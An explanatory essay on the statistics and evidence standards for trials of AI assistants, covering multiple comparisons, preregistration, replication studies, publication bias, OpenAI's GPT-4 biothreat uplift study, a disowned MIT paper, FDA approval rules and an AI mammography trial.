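The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides alpha by the number of tests. With ten tests, each result needs a p-value below 0.5%, and the chance of finding any false effect falls to just under 5%. But readers can't apply the correction unless they know how many outcomes the researchers measured, and a paper that reports only the best of ten outcomes can look the same as one that reports the only outcome measured.

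Repeated checking has a similar effect even with a single outcome. If a team tests its data after every 20 participants, up to 100, and stops as soon as the result is significant, its false-positive rate is about 14% instead of 5%.

### Choices in a study of an assistant

Kelly and colleagues warn that AI trials contain many hidden choices, including the model, the prompts and how researchers process the data. Some of these choices don't arise in a drug trial, because the pill is finished before the trial starts.

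| Choice | How it can create a false benefit | What to fix beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Researchers test three models and report the best | The exact model and version |
| Prompt | They rewrite the assistant's instructions until participants do well, then count those participants | The full wording |
| Interface | They redesign the screen halfway through and analyze only the later sessions | One frozen design |
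| Exclusions | They drop people who "didn't engage" with the assistant | A rule that treats both groups alike |
| Scoring | They switch from accuracy to clarity, or from human graders to an AI grader | The main outcome, the scoring guide and the graders |
| Stopping | They stop recruiting when the result looks good | The sample size, or a planned schedule of checks |

Three models, two prompts, two exclusion rules and two scoring methods allow 24 versions of the same result. A researcher can be misled without running all of them. They might run one, find it disappointing, notice a sensible reason to exclude some participants, and stop looking for problems once the result improves.

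A company has good reason to rewrite a prompt until it works, but it is a mistake to estimate the benefit from the people whose results guided the rewriting. Testing the final version on new participants solves this problem.

### What a preregistration contains

"We will test whether the assistant improves writing" is a hypothesis, but as a preregistration it is nearly useless because it leaves all 24 versions open. A useful one is specific enough that a stranger could do the analysis. For the report-writing trial, it might read:

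*The main outcome is the number of minutes each person takes to write one report that passes a blind quality check. We will recruit 393 people per group and exclude only those who withdraw before learning their group. We will compare the group averages with a two-sided t-test at 5%. All other outcomes are secondary.*

Researchers should preregister the model version, the assistant's instructions and the smallest effect of interest, along with how they will handle missing results, participants in the control group who use AI, and model updates during the study.

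Nobody has to approve an ordinary preregistration. In a registered report, a journal's reviewers assess the question and methods before the researchers collect data, so they can point out a bad control group while there is still time to change it. If the reviewers accept the plan, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever it finds, including a null result, provided the researchers carry it out properly. But review takes time, and an AI model may be out of date by the time the reviewers agree.

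Researchers sometimes have to change their plans, for example when a company withdraws the model halfway through a study. They should report what they had planned, what they did instead, and whether they had seen any results when they decided. Where possible, they should report results under both plans. A change is much less worrying if it was made before anyone saw the data.

Preregistration doesn't fix a poor measure, an unfair comparison, a bad exclusion rule or too small a sample. Researchers can also file several plans and mention only the one that worked, or invent the data. The plan helps only if somebody compares it with the finished paper.

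### The argument in human-computer interaction

*HARK No More* (Cockburn, Gutwin and Dix, 2018) argues for preregistration in this field. Its title refers to "HARKing", or hypothesizing after the results are known. Suppose a trial finds no benefit overall, but the researchers notice that left-handed novices did well with the assistant. If they then report this as something they had predicted, they are using the same data to form the hypothesis and to confirm it. With a dated plan, reviewers can see which predictions were made before the results were known.

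Design researchers have reasonable grounds to object to preregistration. Someone developing a new interface may change it every week after watching people struggle, and may not know which outcome matters until the tenth participant does something unexpected. A plan that forbade such changes would make the design worse. Reviewers may also treat any study that isn't preregistered as second-rate.

The usual reply to the first objection is that preregistration allows exploration as long as researchers label it. A team can explore with its first 30 participants, then write down a prediction and test it on new ones. The team needs a plan if it claims that a prototype makes people 20% faster, but has little need for one if it only describes how people used the prototype. This reply is convincing, but it doesn't address the second objection, about how reviewers behave.

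Human-computer interaction has been slow to adopt preregistration and other transparency practices. *Transparency of CHI Research Artifacts* (2020), a survey of people who had published at CHI, noted that no publication venue in the field had officially adopted guidelines on research transparency. *Apéritif*, a paper about software for writing preregistrations, found that 32 of the 2,874 papers CHI published from 2018 to 2021 (1.11%) linked to a preregistration.

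That percentage is a little unfair, since many CHI papers don't test hypotheses. Ortloff and colleagues' count suggests that roughly 1,350 papers in a four-year period used statistical tests, and counting only those would raise the share to about 2.4%. Of the 47 preregistrations in the 32 papers, 43 were for quantitative studies, so design and interview researchers had hardly tried the practice. CHI authors began to preregister more after Cockburn and colleagues argued for it, though it is hard to show that their paper caused the increase.

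### OpenAI's GPT-4 trial

The published conclusion of OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) depended on how OpenAI handled several outcomes. The study tested whether adding GPT-4 to internet access made dangerous biological information easier to obtain. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university biology course, whom it called students. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4.

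Every participant worked on five written tasks. OpenAI measured accuracy, completeness, innovation, time and self-rated difficulty. The experts who graded the answers didn't know which participants had used GPT-4.

Average accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because only the experts had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions. After a Bonferroni correction, none of the differences was significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction.

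Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that the correction was inappropriate. He argued that researchers need it when they search through many outcomes with no clear idea of what they will find. In his view, this study needed only one test because it was obvious from the start that the question was whether access to the model makes people more accurate.

Five outcomes, five tasks and two groups of people allow 50 comparisons, or 10 for accuracy alone. To see how much the choice of test matters, suppose GPT-4 truly raises accuracy on every task by half a standard deviation, and a person's scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.3. Averaging a person's five scores reduces the noise, so the same improvement equals 0.75 standard deviations of the average. With 25 people on each side of the comparison and the one-sided tests OpenAI used, the chances of detecting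 the improvement are as follows.

| Test | Threshold | Chance of detecting the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all five tasks | 5% | 84% |
| One particular task, no correction | 5% | 54% |
| One particular task, corrected for 10 tests | 0.5% | 19% |
| One particular task, corrected for 50 tests | 0.1% | 8% |

The same real effect can therefore be easy to detect in the average and nearly invisible in any single corrected comparison.

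Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He points out that on each of the five tasks, more experts with GPT-4 than without it reached a high accuracy score, and he compares this to five coin tosses all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if the better biologists happened to be in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to be ahead on every task. He also notes that on one task, four experts with GPT-4 reached the high score, compared with one expert without it. With only five successes in total, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favor about 17% of the time.

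Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, says that the results would have been significant without the correction. OpenAI's footnote supports this only for total accuracy. Choosing total accuracy after seeing the data would also be a flexible choice, even if it is the natural one. Naming it as the main outcome in advance would have prevented most of this dispute. Marcus asks for a single preregistered test with a larger group of experts.

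A strict correction for multiple comparisons reduces false positives but makes false negatives more likely. This is cautious when a company wants to advertise a benefit, because a false positive would lead people to buy something useless. It is less cautious when the feared result is that a model helps people do harm, because a false negative leaves a real danger unnoticed, while a false positive leads to unnecessary precautions. OpenAI also says that false negatives may be much worse in this setting and that common statistical methods aim mainly to prevent false positives.

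OpenAI also acknowledges that the trial could detect only very large effects. The claim of "at most a mild uplift" is therefore hard to defend without a confidence interval that excludes larger effects. How far to relax alpha for such a trial depends on the relative harm of false positives and false negatives, but the researchers should decide before they see which conclusion they would reach at each threshold.

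### When other people repeat the work

Researchers can check a result in three ways. They can run the same analysis on the same data (reproduction), analyze the same data differently (reanalysis), or collect new data (replication), as Marcus's proposal for another trial would do. In April 2026, *Nature* published large studies of all three in the social and behavioral sciences.

| Check | Main study | Result |
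|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 143 papers | 53.6% gave exactly the same numbers, and 73.5% at least roughly the same |
| Reanalysis | 504 new analyses of 100 studies | 74% led to the same conclusion |
| Replication | 274 claims from 164 papers | 55.1% of claims, or 49.3% when each paper counts equally, gave a significant result in the same direction |

The reproduction figures come from *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026). The team began with 600 papers published from 2009 to 2018, but the original researchers made data available for only 24% of them. In the accepted manuscript, 88% of papers were at least roughly reproducible when both data and code were available, compared with 38% when the team had to rebuild the dataset from its original sources. Part of that gap may exist because careful researchers are more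 willing to share data and code.

In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026), at least five analysts reanalysed the data behind each of 100 claims, using whatever methods they thought best. Only 34% of the new effect sizes were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. For 34 of the claims, every analyst reached the original conclusion. The answers were no closer together when samples were larger or analysts were more experienced. All analysts agreed on nearly half of the experiments but less than a third of the observational studies. This is mildly encouraging for randomized trials of assistants, which usually allow a simpler analysis.

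*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) examined 110 more recent articles from journals that require authors to share their data. It found that 72% of significant results stayed significant after reasonable changes to the analysis. When the change affected how the outcome was measured, only 45% did, though that figure is based on just 96 reanalyses. The choice of scoring method in an AI study deserves similar suspicion because it also affects how the outcome is measured.

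The replication results come from Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. The typical effect also shrank, with the median correlation (a measure of association from −1 to 1) falling from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. For two equal groups, these correspond to differences of about 0.52 and 0.20 standard deviations. A team planning a new trial around the first figure would recruit about 60 people per group, whereas the second calls for about 390.

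A failed replication doesn't prove that the original was wrong. Most of the replications had excellent power to detect the originally reported effect, but some could still have missed a much smaller true effect. Tyner and colleagues also chose only positive results to replicate, so some shrinkage in effect sizes was inevitable. Thirteen ways of defining success gave replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, a reply to the study, argues that nobody can call the rate low without first setting a target. That is a fair criticism of how people describe the number, but a buyer doesn't need a target to conclude that one positive study is a weak basis for a large purchase.

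These papers mostly predate modern assistants, so their rates can't be applied directly to AI trials. AI trials are also harder to replicate because the second team may be using a newer model. If that team finds a smaller benefit, the first result may have been a fluke, the people in the control group may have improved, or the new model may suit the task less well. Repeating the trial with the original model would separate these explanations, if the company still offers it.

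### The materials scientists nobody could find

All three kinds of check assume that the original study took place. In November 2024, a doctoral student at MIT posted a paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, describing a trial in which a large, unnamed American company gave an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists. According to The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* (2025), the reported gains were 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product prototypes. The best scientists supposedly gained most. Two leading MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper, and it was cited in testimony to Congress the same month.

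In May 2025 MIT disowned the paper. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) says the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT declined to publish the outcome of its review, citing privacy law. Acemoglu and Autor said nobody should rely on the findings.

Dugan and Lahart, in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (2025), report that the first serious doubts came from outside economics, when Charles Elkan, a computer scientist in San Diego, wrote to the two professors in January. Elkan thought the technology sounded too good for its supposed date, and he knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning. Both companies later told the reporters that they had not run the experiment or shared data with the student. The student told classmates that the data were real but that he had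 faked the agreement to use them.

The paper itself contained warning signs. The BS Detector, written by someone with a background in materials science, points out that practically every outcome improved, with tiny p-values, and that one measure of novelty made little sense across materials as different as metals and polymers. These observations came after MIT's announcement, when they were much easier to make. But earlier drafts also conflicted with each other, as Dugan and Lahart found that the number of research teams fell from 421 in the April 2024 draft to 221 in the September draft.

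Better statistics would probably not have exposed the problem. Anyone can write a preregistration for a trial that never happens, and rerunning an analysis on invented data gives the same numbers. Somebody had to ask the company whether the trial took place, using contact details that didn't come from the student. The World Intellectual Property Organization found that the student had apparently registered the web address corningresearch.com, and could have used it to send convincing emails from "Corning".

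Kelly and colleagues propose levels of openness that help separate these checks. At the first, researchers disclose what they did. At the second, they share the plan, data and code. At the third, an independent party confirms that the materials are complete and that the code produces the published results. The highest level covers reproduction, reanalysis and replication. For company data, the third level should include confirming where the data came from. An auditor can do this inside the company if the records are too sensitive to publish. A similar arrangement could work for OpenAI's biology trial. OpenAI had good reason to keep the tasks and scoring guides secret, but the secrecy prevents most outsiders from judging the scores.

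### Sellers' studies and missing trials

Companies run or pay for many studies of their own assistants, including Microsoft's studies of Copilot and the first study of AI Consult. They have the models, the usage records and the money, so ignoring their research would mean losing some of the largest trials. Funding alone doesn't show that a result is wrong, but a seller can get a flattering result without falsifying anything, by comparing its assistant with a bare word processor, choosing tasks that suit it, or not publishing a disappointing trial.

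A company has an incentive to find a large effect when it tests whether its product helps customers, and no effect when it tests whether the product helps criminals. In OpenAI's trial, the strict correction led to the conclusion that suited the company better. Marcus suspects this was a mistake rather than a deliberate choice, and OpenAI published the footnote that made the criticism possible.

A seller's trial is more convincing if outside researchers control the analysis and can publish it without the seller's approval. A buyer should also ask how many other trials the seller has run, because one good result out of one trial is much better evidence than one out of ten.

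Publication bias, the tendency for positive results to reach print more often than others, can mislead even a reader who collects every published study. Suppose many teams run the report-writing trial with 100 people per group, and the true saving is 3 minutes. About 29% of the trials will find a significant saving, of 5.5 minutes on average. The rest will average about 2 minutes. If all the significant trials appear in print but only a quarter of the others do, the published average will be:

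(0.29 × 5.5 + 0.18 × 2.0) / (0.29 + 0.18) = 4.2 minutes

If a review pools 30 of these published trials, its 95% confidence interval will run from about 3.4 to 4.9 minutes, which excludes the true value of 3. Adding more published trials narrows the interval without moving it closer to the true value.

The social sciences show clear signs of this kind of selection. In a sample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that 89.6% of the claims were statistically significant. Even if every hypothesis were true and every study had 80% power, only about 80% would be significant. Brodeur and colleagues found that published results cluster just past the significance threshold, and that the cluster disappears when other people reanalyze the data. Some of the selection happens within papers, when researchers decide which results to present as their claims.

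The best hint of selective publication in research on AI assistants is that smaller experiments reported larger benefits in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis. Nobody knows how much this selection inflates the analysis's average, because statistical corrections for missing trials depend on assumptions about why the trials are missing. Reviewers can still search for preregistered trials that never produced a paper, ask the researchers for the results, and check whether the average changes when they leave out small trials and those funded by the seller. The search is easier in medicine, where researchers must register many trials before they begin.

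## What human-computer interaction research and clinical trials require

Medical researchers have to register many of their trials in advance, whereas someone with a new chatbot interface can test it on twelve students without registering the study. Each practice makes sense in its own field, because researchers in human-computer interaction mostly want to improve a design, while drug regulators have to decide whether millions of patients should take a drug. Research on AI assistants borrows from both fields, and it goes wrong when people treat a study meant to improve a design as proof that an assistant helps.

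### Why five users can be enough

In a usability test, people try a product while researchers watch for anything that confuses them or goes wrong. If each user has a probability *p* of running into a particular problem, the chance that all *n* users avoid it is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The chance that at least one of them runs into it is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>

In 1993 the usability researchers Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer found that a single user revealed about 31% of a product's problems on average. At that rate, five users would reveal 84%, and Nielsen's advice to test with five users became a rule of thumb across the software industry. The idea was to fix the problems those users found and then test the new version on five more.

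| Share of users who hit the problem | Chance that 5 users reveal it | 12 users | 30 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 41% | 72% | 96% |
| 5% | 23% | 46% | 79% |
| 1% | 5% | 11% | 26% |

The 84% figure also depends on every problem being equally likely to affect a user. Suppose half of a product's problems affect 60% of users and the other half affect 2%. The average is still 31%, but five users will find 99% of the common problems and only 10% of the rare ones, or 54% overall.

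Rare problems matter more when testing an AI assistant than when testing where to put a button. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 out of 100 conversations, researchers need to watch about 300 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They also have to recognize it, which is harder because a user who receives confident, wrong advice may look happy and show none of the confusion that a badly placed button causes.

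The formula doesn't account for a comparison group or an effect size, so a designer can use it to decide how many people to watch, but not how many are needed to show that an assistant helps.

### What people publish at CHI

Caine (2016), in *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, reviewed all 465 papers from the 2014 conference. Of these, 423 included research with participants, describing 606 studies in total. The researchers gave no sample size for 46 studies. Among the other 560, the most common sample size was 12, used in 10% of studies. The median was 18, and 70% of studies had fewer than 30 participants.

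These figures combine very different kinds of research. After removing extreme values, Caine found that in-person experiments averaged 17 participants when everyone tried every version of a design and 26 when separate groups tried different versions. The median remote study had 77. About 44% of the studies contained no statistical analysis, so a power calculation would not have applied to them. Researchers who interview people usually aim for saturation, the point at which more interviews add nothing new.

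Caine defends small studies on several grounds. CHI papers often describe the first research on a new technology, when nobody has the data to calculate a sample size and only four prototypes may exist. Small studies reveal the most obvious usability problems and can give good value for money. No particular number of participants makes a study valid, since each extra participant adds a little less than the one before. Reviewers who reject a paper because its sample is "too small" should therefore explain which purpose it is too small for.

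This is a good defense of early design research, but Caine doesn't extend it to statistical claims. Caine warns that many of the quantitative studies are underpowered, and gives a power of 49% for detecting a large effect when 17 people each try two versions, which looks too low. By the usual calculation, 49% is the power to detect what Cohen called a medium difference (0.5 standard deviations), and the power for a large one (0.8) is about 87%. For a difference of 0.2, however, the power is only about 12%, and many worthwhile time savings are that small.

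If researchers plan to use statistics, Caine advises them to choose their sample size with a power analysis instead of copying it from earlier papers. A sample of 12 may be normal at CHI only because other researchers also found it practical.

### When a design study becomes a claim of benefit

Suppose a team builds an email assistant and watches 12 colleagues use it, rewriting the assistant's instructions after the fourth person and moving a button after the eighth. At the end, ten of the 12 say the assistant saves them time. The team has learned a lot about its design and can reasonably write that most participants *found* the assistant helpful.

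The study of 12 people does not support the broader claim that the assistant helps people get through email faster. Nobody worked without the assistant for comparison, the participants used three different versions of it, and they were colleagues, who tend to be kind. Even if all 12 had finished their task, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate among similar users would extend down to 74%.

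Even with a control group, small studies tend to exaggerate effects, as Shen and Tamkin's pilot with programmers did. They rightly used the pilot only to plan a larger study.

### How medicine gets from small studies to large ones

Medicine also begins with small studies. Drug developers usually test a new drug in stages, which have rough counterparts for an AI assistant.

| Stage | Usual participants | Main question | Rough counterpart for an assistant |
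|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Tens of people, often healthy volunteers | Is the drug safe enough to continue, and at what dose? | Watching a few users and looking for dangerous answers |
| Phase 2 | Up to a few hundred patients | Does it seem to work, and at which dose? | A pilot to settle the model, instructions and tasks |
| Phase 3 | Hundreds to thousands of patients | Do patients do better than with a placebo or the current treatment? | A randomized trial of the final version with its intended users |
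| Phase 4 | People who take the drug after approval | Does it cause rare or slow harm? | Monitoring after release |

A phase 1 trial with 20 volunteers is about as small as a typical CHI study, and for a similar reason. The developers want to find serious problems before exposing more people, and they expect to change the dose. But a company can't normally sell a drug based on phase 1 alone, while a software company can release an assistant after any amount of testing or none.

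Phase 3 trials are confirmatory, meaning they test a claim the researchers have already settled on. They must therefore be registered in advance and have one primary outcome, the result on which the trial succeeds or fails. Registration doesn't guarantee that results will be posted promptly. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved in the United States from 2016 to 2024 and found that researchers took longer on average to post results than the one year the law allows.

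Confirmatory trials also usually use intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in their randomly assigned group whether or not they use the treatment. Suppose 100 office workers get an assistant. Seventy keep using it and take 54 minutes per report. The other 30, who are slower workers, give up on it and take 74. The whole group averages 0.7 × 54 + 0.3 × 74 = 60 minutes, the same as the control group. If the researchers counted only the 70 who kept using the assistant, they would wrongly conclude that it saved 6 minutes per report.

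Studies need a separate plan for detecting harms, which are often rare and may be unexpected. The formula for usability problems also applies to harms. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including even one case, and doctors might not connect that case with the drug. Monitoring therefore has to continue after approval.

Kelly and colleagues apply the same thinking to AI. They want researchers to list possible harms in advance, including loss of skill, overreliance and disruption of people's work, and to look for them in the same way in both groups. They also want researchers to report every harm they find, whether or not it is statistically significant, and to treat a higher dropout rate in one group as a possible sign of harm. Few studies of office assistants do anything like this.

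### Checklists for reporting trials

Readers can judge a trial only if the researchers describe it properly, so medicine has standard checklists for reporting trials. The main one for randomized trials is CONSORT, whose 2025 version has 30 items. Researchers must report, for example, how they looked for harms, whom they included in each analysis, and where readers can find the protocol and data.

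Other guidelines deal with AI. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, the plan researchers write before a trial, which should state the system's intended use, the data it will receive, how people will interact with it and how the team will handle updates. CONSORT-AI covers the finished trial and adds 14 items, such as the algorithm's version, to the ordinary checklist. Kelly and colleagues recommend publishing a completed copy of one of these checklists with every AI trial, medical or not, but note that both guidelines assume a medical setting and a product that stays the same.

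The 2022 DECIDE-AI guideline covers the stage before a large trial, when a few clinicians start using an AI system on real patients. Researchers who follow it report how easy the system was to use, how users' performance changed with practice, what errors occurred and what the developers changed during the study. A good CHI study of a medical assistant would report most of the same information.

These are all reporting guidelines. Researchers can follow one exactly and still describe a trial that has a poor control group and measures the wrong outcome, though a careful reader will then be able to notice these flaws.

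### American drug approval doesn't always take two trials

The rule that a new drug needs two successful trials was never absolute and no longer describes American practice well, though people who want stricter testing of AI often cite it.

The two-trial standard dates to the 1960s, according to BioPharma Dive. In 1997 Congress changed the law to let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with "confirmatory evidence", such as trial results for a related disease or laboratory evidence of how the drug works. The FDA often did so. According to Kaplan, the most common number of studies behind a new drug approval fell to one in 2017.

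In February 2026, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the FDA would by default expect one trial plus confirmatory evidence, which had previously been the exception. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad ran its center for vaccines and other biological products. They argued that scientists now understand much better how drugs work, and that a second trial takes a lot of time and money. They estimated that one such trial costs $30 million to $150 million.

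FDA's revised draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), followed in June and describes two ways to win approval with a single trial. A company can combine an ordinary trial with strong confirmatory evidence, usually from other trials, such as those of the same drug in a closely related disease. Or it can present a "highly persuasive" trial, which results from early-phase research can be enough to confirm.

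A highly persuasive trial should compare the drug with current standard care, use a primary outcome such as death or irreversible harm, and show a benefit large enough to matter to patients. The FDA also expects supportive results on other outcomes and in most subgroups, with little missing data. If there was little reason beforehand to expect the drug to work, the usual significance threshold may not be strict enough.

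This guidance is not final. Comments closed on September 22, and Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* still described it as a draft on December 3, 2026. Makary and Prasad have left their posts. The 1997 law remains the same whether or not the guidance is finalized.

### 250 in 10,000, or 6

Prasad and Makary give the statistical case for two trials before arguing against it. At the usual alpha of 5%, half of all false positives favor the drug, so a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial. Out of 10,000 useless drugs, 250 would pass. To pass two independent trials, a drug has to be lucky twice:

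0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or about 6 in 10,000

These are the chances that a useless drug passes. The share of approved drugs that are useless also depends on how many of the tested drugs work. Suppose companies test 10,000 drugs, 1,000 of them work, and an ordinary trial has 80% power.

| Requirement | Useless drugs that pass (of 9,000) | Working drugs that pass (of 1,000) | Useless share of those that pass | Participants, relative to one ordinary trial |
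|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary trial | 225 | 800 | 22% | 1 |
| Two ordinary trials | 6 | 640 | 0.9% | 2 |
| One large trial with a stricter threshold | 6 | 800 | 0.7% | 2.1 |

If half of the drugs tested worked, only 3% of those that passed one ordinary trial would be ineffective. This is why the FDA considers how plausible it was before a trial that the drug would work.

The last row of the table shows that a single large trial can protect against lucky results as well as two smaller ones can, while rejecting fewer drugs that work. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, has similarly said that the large heart trials he worked on essentially met the statistical criteria behind the two-trial approach (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*).

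A trial's size can't make up for a bad measure or for losing track of the sickest patients, and an exact copy of the trial would have the same flaw. The FDA notes that two trials with different designs can be more persuasive than two identical ones because they are less likely to share a hidden flaw.

A second trial also protects against accidents. Clinical Supply Leader gives the example of a drug supply problem that has a 4% chance of ruining a trial's data. With two independent trials, the chance of losing both is 0.16%. An unannounced model update could do similar damage to a trial of an AI assistant.

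### Objections to the one-trial default

Much of the early criticism was about how the FDA made the change. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, complained to Al-Faruque that a two-page opinion piece was no substitute for a detailed explanation, and asked whether anyone outside the agency had been involved. Califf found the factors in the article reasonable but wanted more detail. Richard Pazdur, who had long led the FDA's cancer center, said the policy and the way it became public were among his reasons for leaving. The June draft gave some of the requested detail but didn't address the complaint about how the FDA reached its decision.

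Kaplan worries that fewer studies, with more of them paid for by industry, weaken the evidence of safety and effectiveness. Since 2001, Europe's drug regulator has accepted single trials with exceptionally compelling results. But its leaders argued in September against making one trial a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader.

Prasad and Makary reply that the FDA also approved ineffective and harmful drugs under the two-trial standard, and that four bad trials are no better than one. Both points are true, but they are weak arguments against asking for two *good* trials. Their better argument is that reviewers can examine one trial more closely, and that a drug's chemistry and biology often give an independent reason to believe the result.

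That argument is weaker for an AI assistant. Prasad and Makary say the FDA may still ask for a second trial if a product works in an unclear or nonspecific way, or if the first trial measured a short-term or surrogate outcome. Nearly every trial of an AI assistant would meet at least one of these conditions. Knowing that a model scores well on a medical exam is also much weaker confirmation than knowing that a drug repairs a faulty enzyme. People have done poorly on medical questions even when using capable models.

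### Medical devices and software face lighter demands

American law treats medical software as a device or leaves it out of FDA regulation, so the drug standard is the wrong comparison for much medical AI. Most moderate-risk devices reach the market when the manufacturer shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. Showing this often requires laboratory tests or a set of old scans, but no new trial with patients. High-risk devices usually need clinical data, but the rules allow more kinds of evidence than they do for drugs, including studies without matched controls and well-documented case histories.

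The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from FDA review by not counting it as a medical device. To qualify, the software must give recommendations to a health professional who can independently check the reasons for them, and it must not analyze medical images or signals. A program that analyzes mammograms therefore needs the FDA's permission, while one that comments on a doctor's written notes, as AI Consult does, might not.

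This exemption rests on the assumption that a busy clinician who can check a recommendation will do so. The law does not require the developer to test that assumption on clinicians. A hospital shouldn't assume that "FDA-cleared" software has improved patients' health in a trial, and it can assume even less about software the FDA never had to review.

### A mammography trial with more than 100,000 women

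Developers of medical AI can run trials as demanding as those for drugs. In Sweden, two radiologists normally examine every screening mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system first scored each image for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas. The AI procedure cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

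The AI saved so much work that it could be useful without finding more cancers, as long as it didn't miss too many. The researchers therefore ran a non-inferiority trial, which is designed to show that a new option is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin.

The primary outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. This is closer to what women care about than the number of cancers detected. A more sensitive test can raise detection by finding slow-growing cancers that would never have caused trouble, but interval cancers become rarer only if screening catches cancers that would otherwise have appeared later. Deaths from breast cancer would be a still closer measure, but a trial that counted them would take many more years.

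Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, under the title *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial established non-inferiority because the upper limit was below the 20% margin. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the interval includes no difference. Detection improved by a statistically significant amount, without an increase in false alarms.

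Even a trial this big was only just large enough. It recorded 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. With so few cancers, the trial would have had less than a one-in-four chance of showing non-inferiority with a 20% margin if the two procedures had been equally good. It succeeded partly because the AI group did better than the control group.

Buyers of AI assistants should know the limits of non-inferiority trials. The FDA explains that finding two options similar could mean that both work or that neither does. The comparison is informative only if earlier trials have shown a large, consistent benefit from the old option. Hardly any office procedure has the decades of trials that breast screening has.

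The other weakness of a non-inferiority trial is that carelessness can help a product pass. If half the radiologists had ignored the AI, the two groups would have looked more alike, and a worse AI might have passed. In an ordinary trial, the same behavior would make a real benefit harder to find. Researchers should therefore supplement the intention-to-treat analysis with one limited to the people who followed the procedure.

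### Emerging standards for AI trials

No regulator requires randomized trials of general-purpose assistants, so researchers are working out their own standards. In a study led from the research organization RAND, Paskov and colleagues contacted 53 people and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025 about what goes wrong in such research. The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one of them randomized trials. The studies had a median of 110 participants and ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000, with only three above 1,000.

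Paskov and colleagues sorted the difficulties into nine challenges and judged how far each one is peculiar to language models.

| How specific to language models | Challenges |
|---|---|
| New | The model changes during the study |
| Familiar, but the usual remedies are inadequate | Choosing a control condition; differences in skill with AI; contamination and spillover; expectations |
| Familiar, and the usual remedies mostly work | Measuring the right thing; recruiting the right people; documenting the study; applying results to other models and later years |

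If this classification is right, AI researchers can take most of what they need from older fields and should concentrate on the five challenges in the upper two rows. The classification is a matter of judgment, however, as the researchers acknowledge. Ten of the 16 practitioners had worked on only one such study, and only one of them worked for an AI company.

Documentation may also deserve higher priority. Three of the 16 studies will probably never be made public because of security or commercial secrecy. One expert complained that AI companies' published reports on their models often omit whether participants had a day or a week for the task. Seven of the studies dealt with worst-case misuse, where such details matter a great deal. Another expert warned that finding no uplift on one route to causing harm doesn't rule out uplift on untested routes.

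The 33 guidelines by Kelly and colleagues are more prescriptive. They follow the four kinds of validity and add a fifth principle, that other people should be able to check and repeat the work. Researchers should choose a single primary outcome in advance, or a composite with justified weights, and make intention-to-treat the main analysis. They should give the control group the same screen layout with the AI features switched off, because a better interface could otherwise explain the result. The title and abstract should say who took part, what the comparison was, and whether the study was an early test or a trial under ordinary conditions.

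Kelly and colleagues' threshold for novel claims is a p-value below 0.005, which would give a useless assistant a 0.25% chance of appearing beneficial. That chance is between the figures for one ordinary drug trial and two. They also want researchers to describe evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of dividing results into significant and nonsignificant.

They would allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. The exception for replications makes sense because an earlier result has already made the claim more plausible. The one for large trials is harder to justify, since a useless assistant passes a test at the 5% level equally often whatever the sample size. Large trials do exaggerate real effects less, but that is a separate problem from false positives.

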